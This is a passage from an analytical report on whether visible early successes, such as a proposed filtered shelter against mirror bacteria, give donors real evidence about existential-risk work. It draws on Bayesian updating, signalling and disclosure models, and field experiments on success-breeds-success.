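The author took the worst plausible air to be that of a dust storm, which can contain about 10<sup>7</sup> living microbes per cubic metre. Four people who each need 40 cubic metres of fresh air a day would use

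4 × 40 × 365 = 58,400 cubic metres a year

The author rounded this up to 10<sup>5</sup>, so about 10<sup>12</sup> microbes would reach the filters in a year. The author cautiously assumed that a single microbe could kill everyone inside, and wanted at most a 1 per cent chance of one getting through. The filters must therefore let through no more than one microbe in 10<sup>14</sup>. Engineers call each tenfold reduction a log, so the target is 14 logs.

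The best evidence that filters can do this comes from plants that handled plutonium during the Cold War. Tests at the Los Alamos laboratory found that filters in series achieved 12 logs on average and 10 at worst. The author gave the Los Alamos figure as 13 in the comments on *Last Line of Defense*. The author was also fairly certain the method could reach 14.

If 10<sup>12</sup> microbes arrive in a year, filters at 12 logs will let in one on average, and filters at 10 logs will let in about a hundred. Even at 12 logs, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 63 per cent, if each microbe gets through independently. The dust-storm figure was meant as a generous upper bound for a whole year, so the real danger may be much smaller. But filters that matched the measured average would still miss the proposal's standard by a factor of 100.

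One commenter raised the more basic objection that people are already covered in bacteria, so a tester could not tell whether a bacterium on the floor had come through the filter. The author replied that a filter treats all particles alike, so engineers can test the filter with harmless dust of the right size, and then check each manufactured unit for leaks, pressure and filtration.

This answers most of the objection. But to observe a filter system achieving 14 logs, a tester would have to send in something like 10<sup>14</sup> particles and find the one that came out. Measuring each filter separately and multiplying the results is far easier, but it assumes that the last filter catches the same share of particles as the first, even though the particles that reach it are those the others missed. For the air pressure, the author had found no experiments at the required level, only calculations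 and an engineering professor's opinion that no particle could enter against the flow. So even the claim that the air inside stays clean, which is only an intermediate result, would rest partly on inference.

#### The price

The first units were to sell for $39,000. For the lower price in the title, the author added up the materials for a plainer shelter housing six people:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
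| Filters and ducts | $3,900 |
| Plastic room | $10,300 |
| Water supply | $4,000 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| Power | $12,000 |
| Food for a year | $7,200 |
| Protective suit | $2,000 |
| Decontamination equipment | $5,000 |
| Total | $46,400 |

That is $7,733 a person. The figure excludes labour and covers only one suit, and *Last Line of Defense* says that power could cost significantly more in places with less sun. Even at several times the price, a single shelter would still be cheap compared with most building projects, and a small team could plausibly finish one.

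#### Guest rooms

The author hoped to get shelters into use before any catastrophe by selling them for other purposes, such as a family's weekend retreat or extra space on the lawn for guests or teenagers. If enough of them were in place, especially more than about 100 within a fairly small area, they might already have lowered existential risk. The author called this an "end-to-end" reduction, meaning that the project would go from the idea all the way to the fall in risk. The EA Forum version made the suggestion directly, while the LessWrong version presented it as speculation by advisers.

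A hundred sales would show that the company can make, deliver and sell the rooms, but very little about whether the rooms protect people. People already pay about $200 a night to sleep in transparent bubble hotels, presumably for reasons other than fear of bacteria. The company would probably sell about as many guest rooms with mediocre filters as with excellent ones, so the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the rooms would keep out mirror bacteria is close to 1. A room on a lawn also lacks the outer building that the design needs against wind, and the owners would have to move it, stock it with food and check the filters before they could rely on it.

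The sales might still be useful. As the author pointed out, a company that already builds shelters has suppliers and experience, and could make more if the danger grew. That is a reason to value the company's production capacity, and the number of shelters sold is only a rough measure of it.

#### Why a hundred units are not a hundred times one

According to *Last Line of Defense*, survival chances rise in steps rather than in proportion to the number of shelters. The first step comes when the shelters hold a minimum viable population, the smallest group that could sustain itself over generations. This would probably take hundreds of units, and even then the survivors' prospects would be unclear. A much higher step comes when the shelters protect enough skilled people to keep a modern society going. Between these steps, the first few hundred extra units would add little, and doubling their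 number would not come close to doubling the chance of rebuilding.

This makes it hard to say what a small success is worth. Suppose that 200 shelters would lower existential risk by 1 basis point and that any smaller number would be useless. A funder who pays for 20 cannot claim a tenth of a basis point. If nobody builds the other 180, the first 20 have a direct value of zero. If the first 20 raise the chance that somebody builds the rest by two percentage points, they are worth 0.02 basis points, all of which depends on other people finishing the work.

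Early units have value, since nobody can reach 200 shelters without building the first 20. An observer who sees those 20 working gains evidence about whether the rest will follow, but has not seen a tenth of the fall in risk.

#### What has happened since

The author planned to build the first unit in early 2025. EA Forum's *Refuges*, a page that collects posts on the subject, has entries up to October 2025 but none about a completed mirror-bacteria shelter. This is only weak evidence that nobody has built one, since a builder might not have written about it there.

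In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) examined how the United States could protect itself against a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment. They found physical defences plausible, using pressurised, filtered shelters with fully enclosed suits as their worked example, but they still mainly recommended building and testing prototypes. The study is probably not independent support for the proposal, since one of its eight authors, Ulrik Horn, appears to have designed the shelter.

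Other people have looked for ways to convert ordinary rooms. *Surviving Mirror Life*, a manual by someone who has tested thousands of buildings for leaks, explains how householders might pressurise a house with its own heating or ventilation fan. Its filtration target is 99.999 per cent, or 5 logs. If the dust-storm figure is right, a building that met this target would admit about ten million of every 10<sup>12</sup> microbes that reached its filters. The two proposals therefore assume very different standards of air cleanliness, and a shelter could meet one while falling far short of the other. The manual also calls for many more field tests. Staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) have tried sealing a room with tape and towels, and cut the particles that are hardest to filter about thirtyfold, or roughly 1.5 logs. This is a real intermediate result, but it is far from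 either target.

### Early feedback and layers of proxies

The shelter helps to settle the disagreement about charity evaluators between the biosecurity researcher, who valued feedback from early steps, and the sceptic, who called those steps proxies. Both qualified their positions. The researcher expected technical work to succeed most often where the feedback is solid and the steps are well connected to reducing risk. The sceptic accepted that biosecurity may have unusually clear feedback compared with fields such as AI governance, and that one can compare projects within a narrow field, such as two methods of identifying known pathogens. But the sceptic worried that someone who concentrates on such comparisons can easily lose sight of whether the whole field is achieving much. The sceptic concluded only that precise figures for the work's effect on existential risk would be of little use,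 not that the work wasn't worth doing.

The following guesses, which are purely illustrative, show how both can be right. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a mirror-bacteria catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. There is a 10 per cent chance that enough people will be in shelters in time, a 50 per cent chance that the air in the shelters will stay clean, and a 10 per cent chance that the inhabitants will have enough food and will eventually be able to come out. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The shelters then lower existential risk by

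0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or 0.5 basis points

A convincing test raises the chance of clean air to 90 per cent and the project's estimated value to 0.9 basis points, nearly double what it was. The researcher can fairly call that good feedback. But if the chance of surviving on the available food is really 1 per cent instead of 10, the shelters are worth only 0.09 basis points, and no test of the air could have shown this. Food is a serious worry. One commenter on *Last Line of Defense* thought mirror bacteria mainly threatened the food supply, which shelters do not protect, and the author agreed that food was probably harder to solve than water.

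A funder choosing what to test will often learn most from testing the step she is least sure about, which may not be the step that would attract the most publicity. For example, an experiment in feeding six people from a sealed room for a year would make a less exciting announcement than a new shelter, but it might change her estimate of the work's chance of success more.

The sceptic recommended judging people by their track records and the quality of their reasoning, which is roughly what grantmakers ask for when they ask donors to trust them. A small success is quite useful for judging people this way. In the earlier example, it raised the funder's confidence in the team from 50 to 89 per cent, and a competent team may later work on something more important than its first project. So the first premise still has some force even on the sceptic's view, provided that donors treat the win as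 evidence about the people.

### When outsiders can believe a success

Most donors cannot inspect the filters themselves, so they have to decide whether a reported success means what it seems to mean. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out a condition under which such a signal is reliable, using the example of education and jobs.

Employers can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive she is. Suppose they pay a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs an unproductive worker 1, because she finds studying hard, and costs a productive worker one half. Meeting the requirement raises either worker's wage by 1 but costs the unproductive worker y and the productive worker y/2. The unproductive worker will therefore not study if y is more than 1, while the productive worker will study if y is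 less than 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only productive workers study, and employers can rely on the qualification.

In Spence's model, education is a credible signal of productivity because it is easier for more productive workers to get. If it were equally hard for both kinds of worker, both would get it or neither would, and a certificate would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Education does not make anyone more productive in the model, so a signal can be perfectly credible and do no other good. For example, a shelter can demonstrate its builders' skill even if it is never needed.

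A bad team can announce a plan for a shelter as easily as a good team can, so the announcement should persuade nobody. Selling guest rooms is not much better evidence that the shelter would protect people, since good filters cost money and do little to attract guests. A test by an outside laboratory is more credible if the team promises in advance to publish the result, because a team with a leaking shelter would expect to pay for the test and then fail it publicly.

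A laboratory test can separate good filters from bad ones, but no similar test shows whether work lowers existential risk. If two teams build equally well, the one whose shelters will never matter can pass the air test as cheaply as the one whose shelters will save humanity. Spence's condition can therefore hold for competence but fail for whether the work lowers existential risk, which is what donors most want to know.

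### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention can even count against the people who did it. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired a lot of software that stored years as two digits and might have confused 2000 with 1900. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. This is the preparedness paradox, in which a threat looks smaller than it was because precautions prevented the disaster. People still disagree about how much the repairs mattered, since some countries that had spent much less on them also had few serious failures.

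When precautions avert a real threat, Bayes' rule implies that the observers who had least faith in the precautions will be misled the most. Suppose an observer gives even odds that a threat is real, and a 20 per cent chance that the precautions would work if it were. Nothing then happens. This was certain if the threat was not real, but only 20 per cent likely if it was, so the observer's confidence that the threat was real falls from 50 per cent to about 17. An observer with the same starting odds who had thought the precautions 90 per cent likely to work would still be about 47 per cent confident.

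Intermediate results can reduce the problem if people see them early enough. A programmer could set the clock on a spare computer forward to 2000 and show that the old software failed and the repaired version ran. That would be evidence that the danger was real and that the remedy worked. Nobody can safely give such a demonstration with mirror bacteria, because it would mean making some. The RAND report described by Homeland Security Newswire warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

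In a reply under *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as ~$10,000/person*, someone who is evidently the author agreed that stopping a biological catastrophe is better than preparing for one, and hoped that the main effect of producing many shelters would be to strengthen the case for ending dangerous mirror-life research. If that happened, the project could lower existential risk without anyone ever needing a shelter, but a donor who counted only the people sheltered would record it as a failure.

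## When trying for a visible success pays in expectation

A team that announces a test in advance may fail it in public. If a pass would make donors more confident that work on existential risk can succeed, a failure must make them less confident. The argument for signalling value omits this possible loss of confidence in the step from its first premise, that a win is evidence, to its second, that trying for a win has positive signalling value in expectation. The second premise is true of some donors and false of others, depending on how their giving changes with their confidence.

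### What a donor expects to believe

A donor's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it. Let q be her credence that work on existential risk is tractable, meaning that more money for it would lower the risk by a worthwhile amount. A team is about to try for a demonstrated win. She thinks it has a chance a of succeeding if the work is tractable, and a smaller chance b if it is not. Her overall estimate of the chance of a win is therefore

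P(win) = qa + (1 − q)b

By Bayes' rule, her credence will be qa / P(win) after a win and q(1 − a) / P(failure) after a failure. Suppose that q is 0.2, a is 0.6 and b is 0.1. Then

P(win) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2

Credence after a win = 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6

Credence after a failure = 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1

The attempt doesn't raise her credence on average, even though a win would triple it and a failure would only halve it, because a failure is four times as likely. Her average later credence is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, the same as her present credence. (The chance of a win is also 0.2, but only by coincidence.)

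The same thing happens with any other numbers. Weighting each later credence by its probability gives

P(win) × qa / P(win) + P(failure) × q(1 − a) / P(failure) = qa + q(1 − a) = q

If the donor expected the test to leave her more confident on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. People often call this principle conservation of expected evidence.

The rule also holds for a harder project. Suppose the team picks one with half the chance of success in either case, so that a is 0.3 and b is 0.05. A win would still raise her credence to 0.6, and a failure would lower it only to about 0.16, because she already expected the project to fail. But a win is now only 10 per cent likely, so her credence after the result still averages 0.2.

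### Three donors

Credence does not pay for anything, so the next step is to ask how much a donor gives at each level of credence. Write F(c) for the amount she gives at credence c. The expected change in her giving when a team tries for a win, S, is

S = P(win) × F(after win) + P(failure) × F(after failure) − F(q)

The table applies this to three hypothetical donors, all with the credences above. The newcomer gives $10 million if her credence is at least 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The proportional donor gives $10 million multiplied by her credence. The existing supporter gives $10 million unless her credence falls below 0.15, in which case she stops giving.

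| | Gives now | After a win | After a failure | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | $0 | $10M | $0 | +$2M |
| Proportional donor | $2M | $6M | $1M | $0 |
| Existing supporter | $10M | $10M | $0 | −$8M |

The newcomer gives nothing yet, so a failure loses the field no money, while a win, which has a one in five chance, brings in $10 million. The existing supporter already gives all she is going to give, so a win adds nothing, while a failure, which is 80 per cent likely, loses her support.

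People who argue for demonstrated wins are usually thinking of newcomers, but the few large funders who pay for most of the work are existing supporters. With these figures, it would take four newcomers to make up for the expected loss of one supporter. Experiments and surveys are needed to learn how real donors respond, but we clearly can't assume the sign of S.

The harder project is safer with the existing supporter. If it fails, her credence drops to 0.16, which is still above her limit, so she keeps giving and S is zero. For the newcomer, S is $1 million, half of what it was for the easier project. A team that depends on its present funders may therefore do better with a project everybody knows is a long shot than with one it should be able to finish.

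S can also be very sensitive to b, the chance of succeeding even if the work is intractable. As b rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the newcomer's S rises from $2 million to $2.4 million, because a win becomes more likely and is still just enough to persuade her. Above 0.15, S falls to zero because a win no longer lifts her credence to 0.5. In practice b may well be high, as it was for the air test of the hypothetical shelter. A pass raised the funder's credence that the project would lower the risk only from 10 to 12 per cent, and a failure would have lowered it to about 8. A donor who gives either a fixed sum or nothing will not change her gift because of such a result unless her threshold lies between 8 and 12 per cent.

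### The shape of the response

The three donors are cases of a general result in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, a sender chooses which test to run, and a receiver sees the result, updates by Bayes' rule, and acts. The sender cares about the receiver's action but cannot distort the result. The receiver knows that the sender chose the test to influence her.

A graph of the donor's giving against her credence shows how the result works. A straight line joins the points on the curve for her credence after a win and after a failure. Her average credence after the test equals her present one, so the line's height at her present credence is her expected giving after the test. S is the distance from the curve up to the line at that credence.

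If the curve is convex (bends upwards), the line lies above it and S is positive. A donor who gives $10 million times the square of her credence gives $0.4 million now and an average of $0.8 million after the test. If the curve is concave (levels off), the line lies below it and S is negative. A donor who gives $10 million times the square root of her credence gives about $4.5 million now and an average of about $4.1 million after the test. If the curve is straight, as it is for the proportional donor, S is zero whatever the test.

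Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that if the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's beliefs, no test can benefit the sender on average. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a new policy. The bureaucrat works harder the better he thinks of the policy, but each further improvement in his opinion adds less effort. If the two start with the same beliefs, the politician cannot design a pilot scheme that makes the bureaucrat work harder on average.

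A donor with a threshold has a curve that is neither convex nor concave, and here the choice of test matters a good deal. Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example is a prosecutor and a judge. Both think the defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation she always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when he is innocent. It points to guilt in 60 per cent of cases:

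0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

In half of those cases the defendant is guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

A team could treat the newcomer in the same way. It would raise the most money from her with a test that it is certain to pass if the work is tractable and has a 25 per cent chance of passing if it is not. The chance of a pass is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, a pass lifts her credence to exactly 0.5, and S is $4 million, twice what a perfectly revealing test would raise. The existing supporter is already at her maximum, so no test can raise more from her, and the team should avoid any test that might lower her credence below 0.15.

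### When the team is more confident than the donor

These calculations use the donor's own estimate of the chance of a win. The team often has a higher one. Suppose its members are 80 per cent sure that the work is tractable. They put the chance of a win at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so they expect the donor's credence to rise from 0.2 to an average of 0.35:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

A critic with a credence of 0.05 puts the chance of a win at 12.5 per cent and expects the donor's credence to fall to about 0.16. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that this pattern holds roughly in general. When two people start with different beliefs, each expects a more informative test to bring the other closer, on average, to their own initial belief.

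This helps to explain why people who already work on existential risk are so hopeful about demonstrations. With the proportional donor, the team would put S at +$1.5 million and the critic would put it at about −$0.4 million. They disagree about S because they disagree about whether the work is tractable, so the team's optimism about a demonstration is not a separate reason to fund one. An adviser should use her own credence to estimate the chance of a win and the donor's credence to predict the donor's reaction. With the existing supporter, even the team would put S at −$5 million, so it should expect to lose money from that donor.

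### Failures that nobody hears about

A team can raise S by announcing wins and keeping quiet about failures, if donors read nothing into silence. The proportional donor then gives $6 million after a win and still gives $2 million otherwise, so S rises from zero to $0.8 million. The existing supporter never hears of a failure and keeps giving, so her S rises from −$8 million to zero.

But a donor who knows that the team tried, and that it would have announced a success, can infer from silence that it failed. Her credence falls to 0.1, just as if the team had admitted failure. Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the reasoning with a merchant who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. He knows how many apples are in a box, and he may keep quiet or be vague, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, customers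 can conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples in it he would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they can conclude that there are exactly six. Customers assume the lowest number consistent with his statement, so he may as well tell them the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman and a buyer, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also considered a buyer who has time to take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the few most favourable to him, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a charity's annual report describes three of the year's twelve projects, a donor can assume that the other nine went no better than the weakest of the three.

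Both arguments depend on strong conditions. Statements must be cheap to make and possible to check, and the buyer must be able to tell that the seller is holding something back. Donors often have no idea whether a team has tried anything. Suppose the proportional donor thinks there is an even chance that any given team has tried for a win. Silence then lowers her credence to about 0.16, and she gives a quiet team $1.56 million. A team that never tries gets that sum for certain. One that tries can expect

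0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1.56 = $2.44 million

So every team has a reason to try. Once the donor realises this, she assumes that any team with no success to show has tried and failed, and gives it only $1 million. A team that tries can now expect $2 million, the same as if no team had tried. Each team gains by trying, given what the others do, but together they raise no more money than before and have to pay for the attempts.

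Being able to hide failures can also change which project a team picks. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, imagined an agent with two options, one that is certain to produce an outcome worth 4 and a gamble that produces 6 or 0 with equal probability. An observer cannot see which he chose. He wants her to think as highly of the outcome as possible, and there is some chance, say 40 per cent, that he will obtain proof of it, which he can show or hide. If she expects the safe project, silence leaves her estimate at 4. He can then do better by secretly gambling, showing her a 6 and hiding a 0:

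0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4) = 4.4

A sensible observer expects the agent to gamble, so she lowers her estimate to 2.25 when he is silent. Her estimate then averages 3, the true average value of the gamble. With no control over what she learned, he would have chosen the safe project and earned 4. In the general version of the model, he can lose up to about half of the best payoff available to him. If instead only a rival who wants to make him look bad can release the results, he becomes too cautious.

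Real people do not always treat silence so harshly. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and receivers tended to think too well of senders who stayed silent. A team may therefore gain for a while from hiding failures, at the expense of donors who trust it.

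Announcing good news can make the sender look worse. The economist Theodore To (2005) studied cases in which the audience has some information of its own about the sender. Among senders with good news, the weakest gain the most by reporting it, so a sender who reports a modest achievement may seem to have nothing better to report, and may do better to let a third party report it. A respected biosecurity laboratory that issued a press release about a single passed filter test could have this problem, but an unknown team probably would not.

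Medicine has a partial remedy for hidden failures. As Kamenica and Gentzkow mention, major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. A team working on existential risk could likewise publish its target and deadline in advance, so that donors would know that silence after the deadline meant failure. This would make a success more convincing to the newcomer, but it would also bring back the expected loss of $8 million from the existing supporter, which gives established teams a reason not to publish their targets.

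### Why losing money can be good for the world

So far S has measured only the money the field can expect to gain or lose. But a field can lose money because donors have learned that it was not a good use of their funds, and that may be an improvement. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that makes this precise.

Good compared choosing an act now with making a free observation first and then choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reports that Good proved the expected utility of observing first is always at least as great as that of choosing at once. Someone who observes first can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of a single act for all of them. She cannot expect to do worse, since she could always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. She expects to do strictly better unless the same act would be best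 whatever she saw. Torsell traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

To apply the theorem to the existing supporter, suppose that $10 million for the field lowers existential risk by 10 basis points if the work is tractable and by nothing if it is not. Her best alternative is some other project that would certainly lower the risk by 1.5 basis points. This explains her threshold, because at a credence of 0.15 the two are equally good. Without a test she supports the field and expects a reduction of 0.2 × 10 = 2 basis points. With a test she keeps supporting it after a win, when her expected reduction is 6 basis points, and switches to the alternative after a failure:

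0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4 basis points

In expectation, the field loses $8 million and the world gains 0.4 basis points. If the money for the test would otherwise have gone to the alternative, it is worth paying up to about $2.7 million for the test.

The money a test raises can be a poor guide to how much good it does. Suppose the newcomer currently spends her $10 million on something certain to lower existential risk by 5 basis points, which is why her threshold is 0.5. The table compares three tests a team could run for her.

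| Chance of passing if tractable | Chance of passing if not | Change in funding for the field | Change in expected risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | +$2M | 0.2 bp |
| 100% | 0% | +$2M | 1 bp |
| 100% | 25% | +$4M | 0 bp |

The test that raises the most money does no good, because a newcomer who sees a pass still has no reason to prefer the field to what she was already funding. The perfectly revealing test raises half as much but is the most valuable of the three, so a team that chose its demonstration by its effect on fundraising would pick the wrong one.

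The conclusion of Good's theorem depends on the assumptions in its proof, and the philosopher Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls it "clearly false" as a general claim. One assumption is that gathering evidence does not change what the decision depends on. A public test of DNA screening could violate this by showing attackers where the gaps are. The theorem also assumes that the donor updates correctly. A donor who took one failed shelter as proof that nothing can be done about pandemics might well make worse decisions after the test than before.

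The gain is also a gain by the donor's own standards. If the existing supporter would spend the money on an opera house instead, a failed test takes it away from work on existential risk. The expected reduction in risk then falls from 2 basis points to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. She may be satisfied with the opera house, but someone whose only concern is existential risk should regard the test as harmful. A careful estimate of signalling value therefore has to include where the money goes when funding falls.

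### Choosing what to watch

Good's theorem shows that free evidence is worth having, but a funder still has to decide which evidence to look for. Large scientific programmes face this problem too. The International Space Station costs well over $2 billion a year, and NASA has said that nobody may yet know what the station's most important discovery will be. *Waypoints for Evaluating Big Science* (Bianco, Gerhart and Nicolson-Crotty, 2017) argues that such programmes are hard to justify to the public as good investments at almost any point in their lives. The same researchers later modelled how a funder might use waypoints, which are intermediate steps towards a result.

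The clearest example in *Selling Science* (Bianco, Gerhart and Nicholson-Crotty, 2018), an early draft of the model, is drug trials. The paper cites estimates that 63.2 per cent of drugs entering the first phase of human trials pass it and that 9.6 per cent eventually win approval in the United States. Passing the first phase therefore raises a drug's chance of approval from 9.6 to about 15.2 per cent, while failing reduces it to zero. These figures obey conservation of expected evidence, since 63.2 per cent of about 15.2 per cent is 9.6 per cent.

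In the model, a funder supports a project and will not learn for a long time whether it is good or bad. She can watch whether it reaches a waypoint, then renew it or switch to an alternative. Ideally almost every good project would reach the waypoint and almost every bad one would miss it, but such waypoints are rare, so Bianco and colleagues compared imperfect ones. A "necessary" waypoint, at one extreme, is reached by every good project and half the bad ones, so missing it proves the project is bad. A "sufficient" waypoint, at the other extreme, is reached by half the good projects and none of the bad ones, so reaching it proves the project is good. For a research project, publishing in any refereed journal is roughly a necessary waypoint, and publishing in a leading one is closer to a sufficient waypoint.

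They found that one of the extremes is always best. If the current project looks better than the alternative, the funder should watch a necessary waypoint, and if it looks worse, she should watch a sufficient one. Evidence is useful only if it can change her decision, so a funder who intends to renew needs a test that could reveal a bad project, and one who intends to leave needs a test that could reveal a good one. A later passage in the draft mistakenly swaps the two kinds of waypoint.

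The same calculation works for a whole field. The existing supporter prefers the field to her alternative, and the newcomer prefers her alternative to the field. With a credence of 0.2 and the same payoffs as before, the two kinds of waypoint have these effects:

| | Change in funding | Change in expected risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Existing supporter, necessary waypoint | −$4M | 0.6 bp |
| Existing supporter, sufficient waypoint | −$9M | 0.35 bp |
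| Newcomer, necessary waypoint | $0 | 0 bp |
| Newcomer, sufficient waypoint | +$1M | 0.5 bp |

The right thing to show a newcomer is therefore an impressive success that only tractable work could produce. An existing supporter learns more from a routine step that any worthwhile programme should complete, such as building a prototype on time.

The team will not always want to cooperate. In the model, pursuing a waypoint has a cost, so the team does it only if the funder would otherwise switch, a hit would change her mind, and the chance of a hit exceeds the cost as a share of the funding. A team facing the newcomer and the original test, which has a 20 per cent chance of a win, would spend up to $2 million trying for her $10 million. A team whose funder already intends to renew has no reason to pursue any waypoint, since it can only lose by doing so. The existing supporter, who would benefit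 from the evidence, must therefore make pursuing a waypoint a condition of the grant.

How strong a signal an achievement sends can also depend on when it comes. Bianco and colleagues pointed out that a publication very early in a drug programme is a strong sign of promise, while not having one means little. Late in the programme, a publication means little, but not having one is a bad sign. Similarly, a working mirror-bacteria shelter would have been striking within a few months of the proposal in December 2024, whereas ten years of funding without one would be discouraging.

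The model is untested, and existential risk lacks the records that make waypoints so useful in medicine. Drug companies know what passing the first phase is worth because many drugs have gone on to approval or rejection. No project on existential risk has reached an end that anyone could observe and compare with its early results, so a funder has to guess both a and b. She may still be able to rank tests, because she can more easily judge that any competent programme would complete a step, or that a success would be very surprising if the work were intractable, than put a figure on either.

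## How donors and workers respond to success

The argument's third premise is that donors and talented people respond to a demonstrated win. So far this report has illustrated it only with hypothetical donors, but economists and sociologists have run experiments on how real people respond to success in crowdfunding, petitions, aid and scientific research. None of the experiments below concerned existential risk, so it is unclear how far the results carry over.

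People may respond to a success because they treat it as evidence of quality, as when a donor supports a team because its filters passed an outside test. They may also be following other people, as when someone signs a petition because thousands have already signed it. The two are hard to separate, because a crowd of supporters is itself weak evidence that some of them looked into the project. Almost any success will persuade donors who respond to popularity, but if donors respond to evidence, a success will persuade them only as far as it proves something. A small success usually proves little about existential risk.

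### Giving out successes at random

*Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments on four websites in which researchers gave people successes they had not earned and watched how other users responded. On Kickstarter, where people ask the public to pay for creative work, the researchers picked 200 new projects with no funding and donated a small share of the target to 100 of them, chosen at random. On Epinions, which paid people for product reviews that users found helpful, they picked 305 new reviews they considered very helpful and rated a random selection of them "very helpful". On Wikipedia they gave an award to some of 521 highly productive editors, and on Change.org they added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions.

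| Site | Measure of later success | Without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | Projects that received a donation from someone else | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | Positive ratings from other users after two weeks | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia | Editors who received another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | Petitions that gained another signature | 52% | 66% |

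Healy (2014), *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*, gives the Kickstarter and Epinions figures, and a news release from the State University of New York gives the other two pairs. The Kickstarter result is the most striking. With 100 projects in each group, the true difference is probably between about 18 and 44 percentage points. The average number of later donations also rose, from 1.11 to 2.49.

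Because the researchers chose the lucky projects at random, those projects were on average no better than the others. Later backers could not know this. Some may have assumed that the first donor had studied the project, while others may just have disliked being first. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that an early success can help a team raise money even when it is no evidence of the project's quality. It also suggests that donors may not be able to tell good projects from lucky ones.

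### What further successes add

In a follow-up on Kickstarter, the researchers gave some projects nothing, others one donation worth 1 per cent of the target, and others four such donations from different people. According to Healy, 32 per cent of the projects given nothing later received money from somebody else, compared with 74 per cent of those given one donation and 87 per cent of those given four. The first donation therefore added 42 percentage points and the next three added 13. That 13-point difference was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

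In Quartz's *To jumpstart your favorite cause help early*, van de Rijt concluded that the first success matters most. He advised people who want to build support for a cause to make modest, visible gifts to several charities that do similar work. The figures support his conclusion less firmly than they seem to, because they measure only whether a project received any later donation, and that share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The share of projects that received no later donation fell from 26 per cent with one early donor to 13 per cent with four. The extra donors may therefore have halved the failure rate, and an experiment with more projects might have detected this.

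The petitions gave the weakest result of the original four experiments. The average number of later signatures rose only from 1.74 to 2.32, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore tried again with 400 petitions of their own. Each petition asked one of the 50 American states for one of four tax changes to reduce inequality, on either moral or economic grounds. Sixty students and staff who supported all the petitions supplied the starting signatures, which numbered 5, 23, 41 or 59 per petition. Even 59 was too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular ones, so the extra signatures could work only by influencing visitors who saw the number.

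| Signatures at the start | Average later signatures, leaving out people who signed more than one petition |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 0.81 |

The effect was tiny, since it took about 150 early signatures to produce one more. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who signed several petitions, one of whom signed 321. They expected popularity to matter more where supporters are friends, or where a popular campaign reaches new readers. Every petition began with at least five names, so the experiment could not test the step from none to one, which mattered most on Kickstarter.

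If something similar holds for existential risk, the signalling value of a success depends on how many the audience has already heard of. The next easily understood success might well be the first that the sceptical friend of the forum user who asked for examples has heard of. It would add less for a foundation that has funded the field for ten years, just as another early donor adds less to a project that already has several.

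### Winning a grant by a narrow margin

Research grant reviewers study an application far more closely than most people study a petition, so they are probably a better guide to how large funders behave. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines the main source of grants for young scientists in the Netherlands. The Matthew effect is the tendency of past success to bring more success.

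The Dutch programme scores applicants and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have almost the same scores, so who wins among them is nearly random. The researchers compared the narrow winners and narrow losers of a €250,000 early-career grant and followed them for years.

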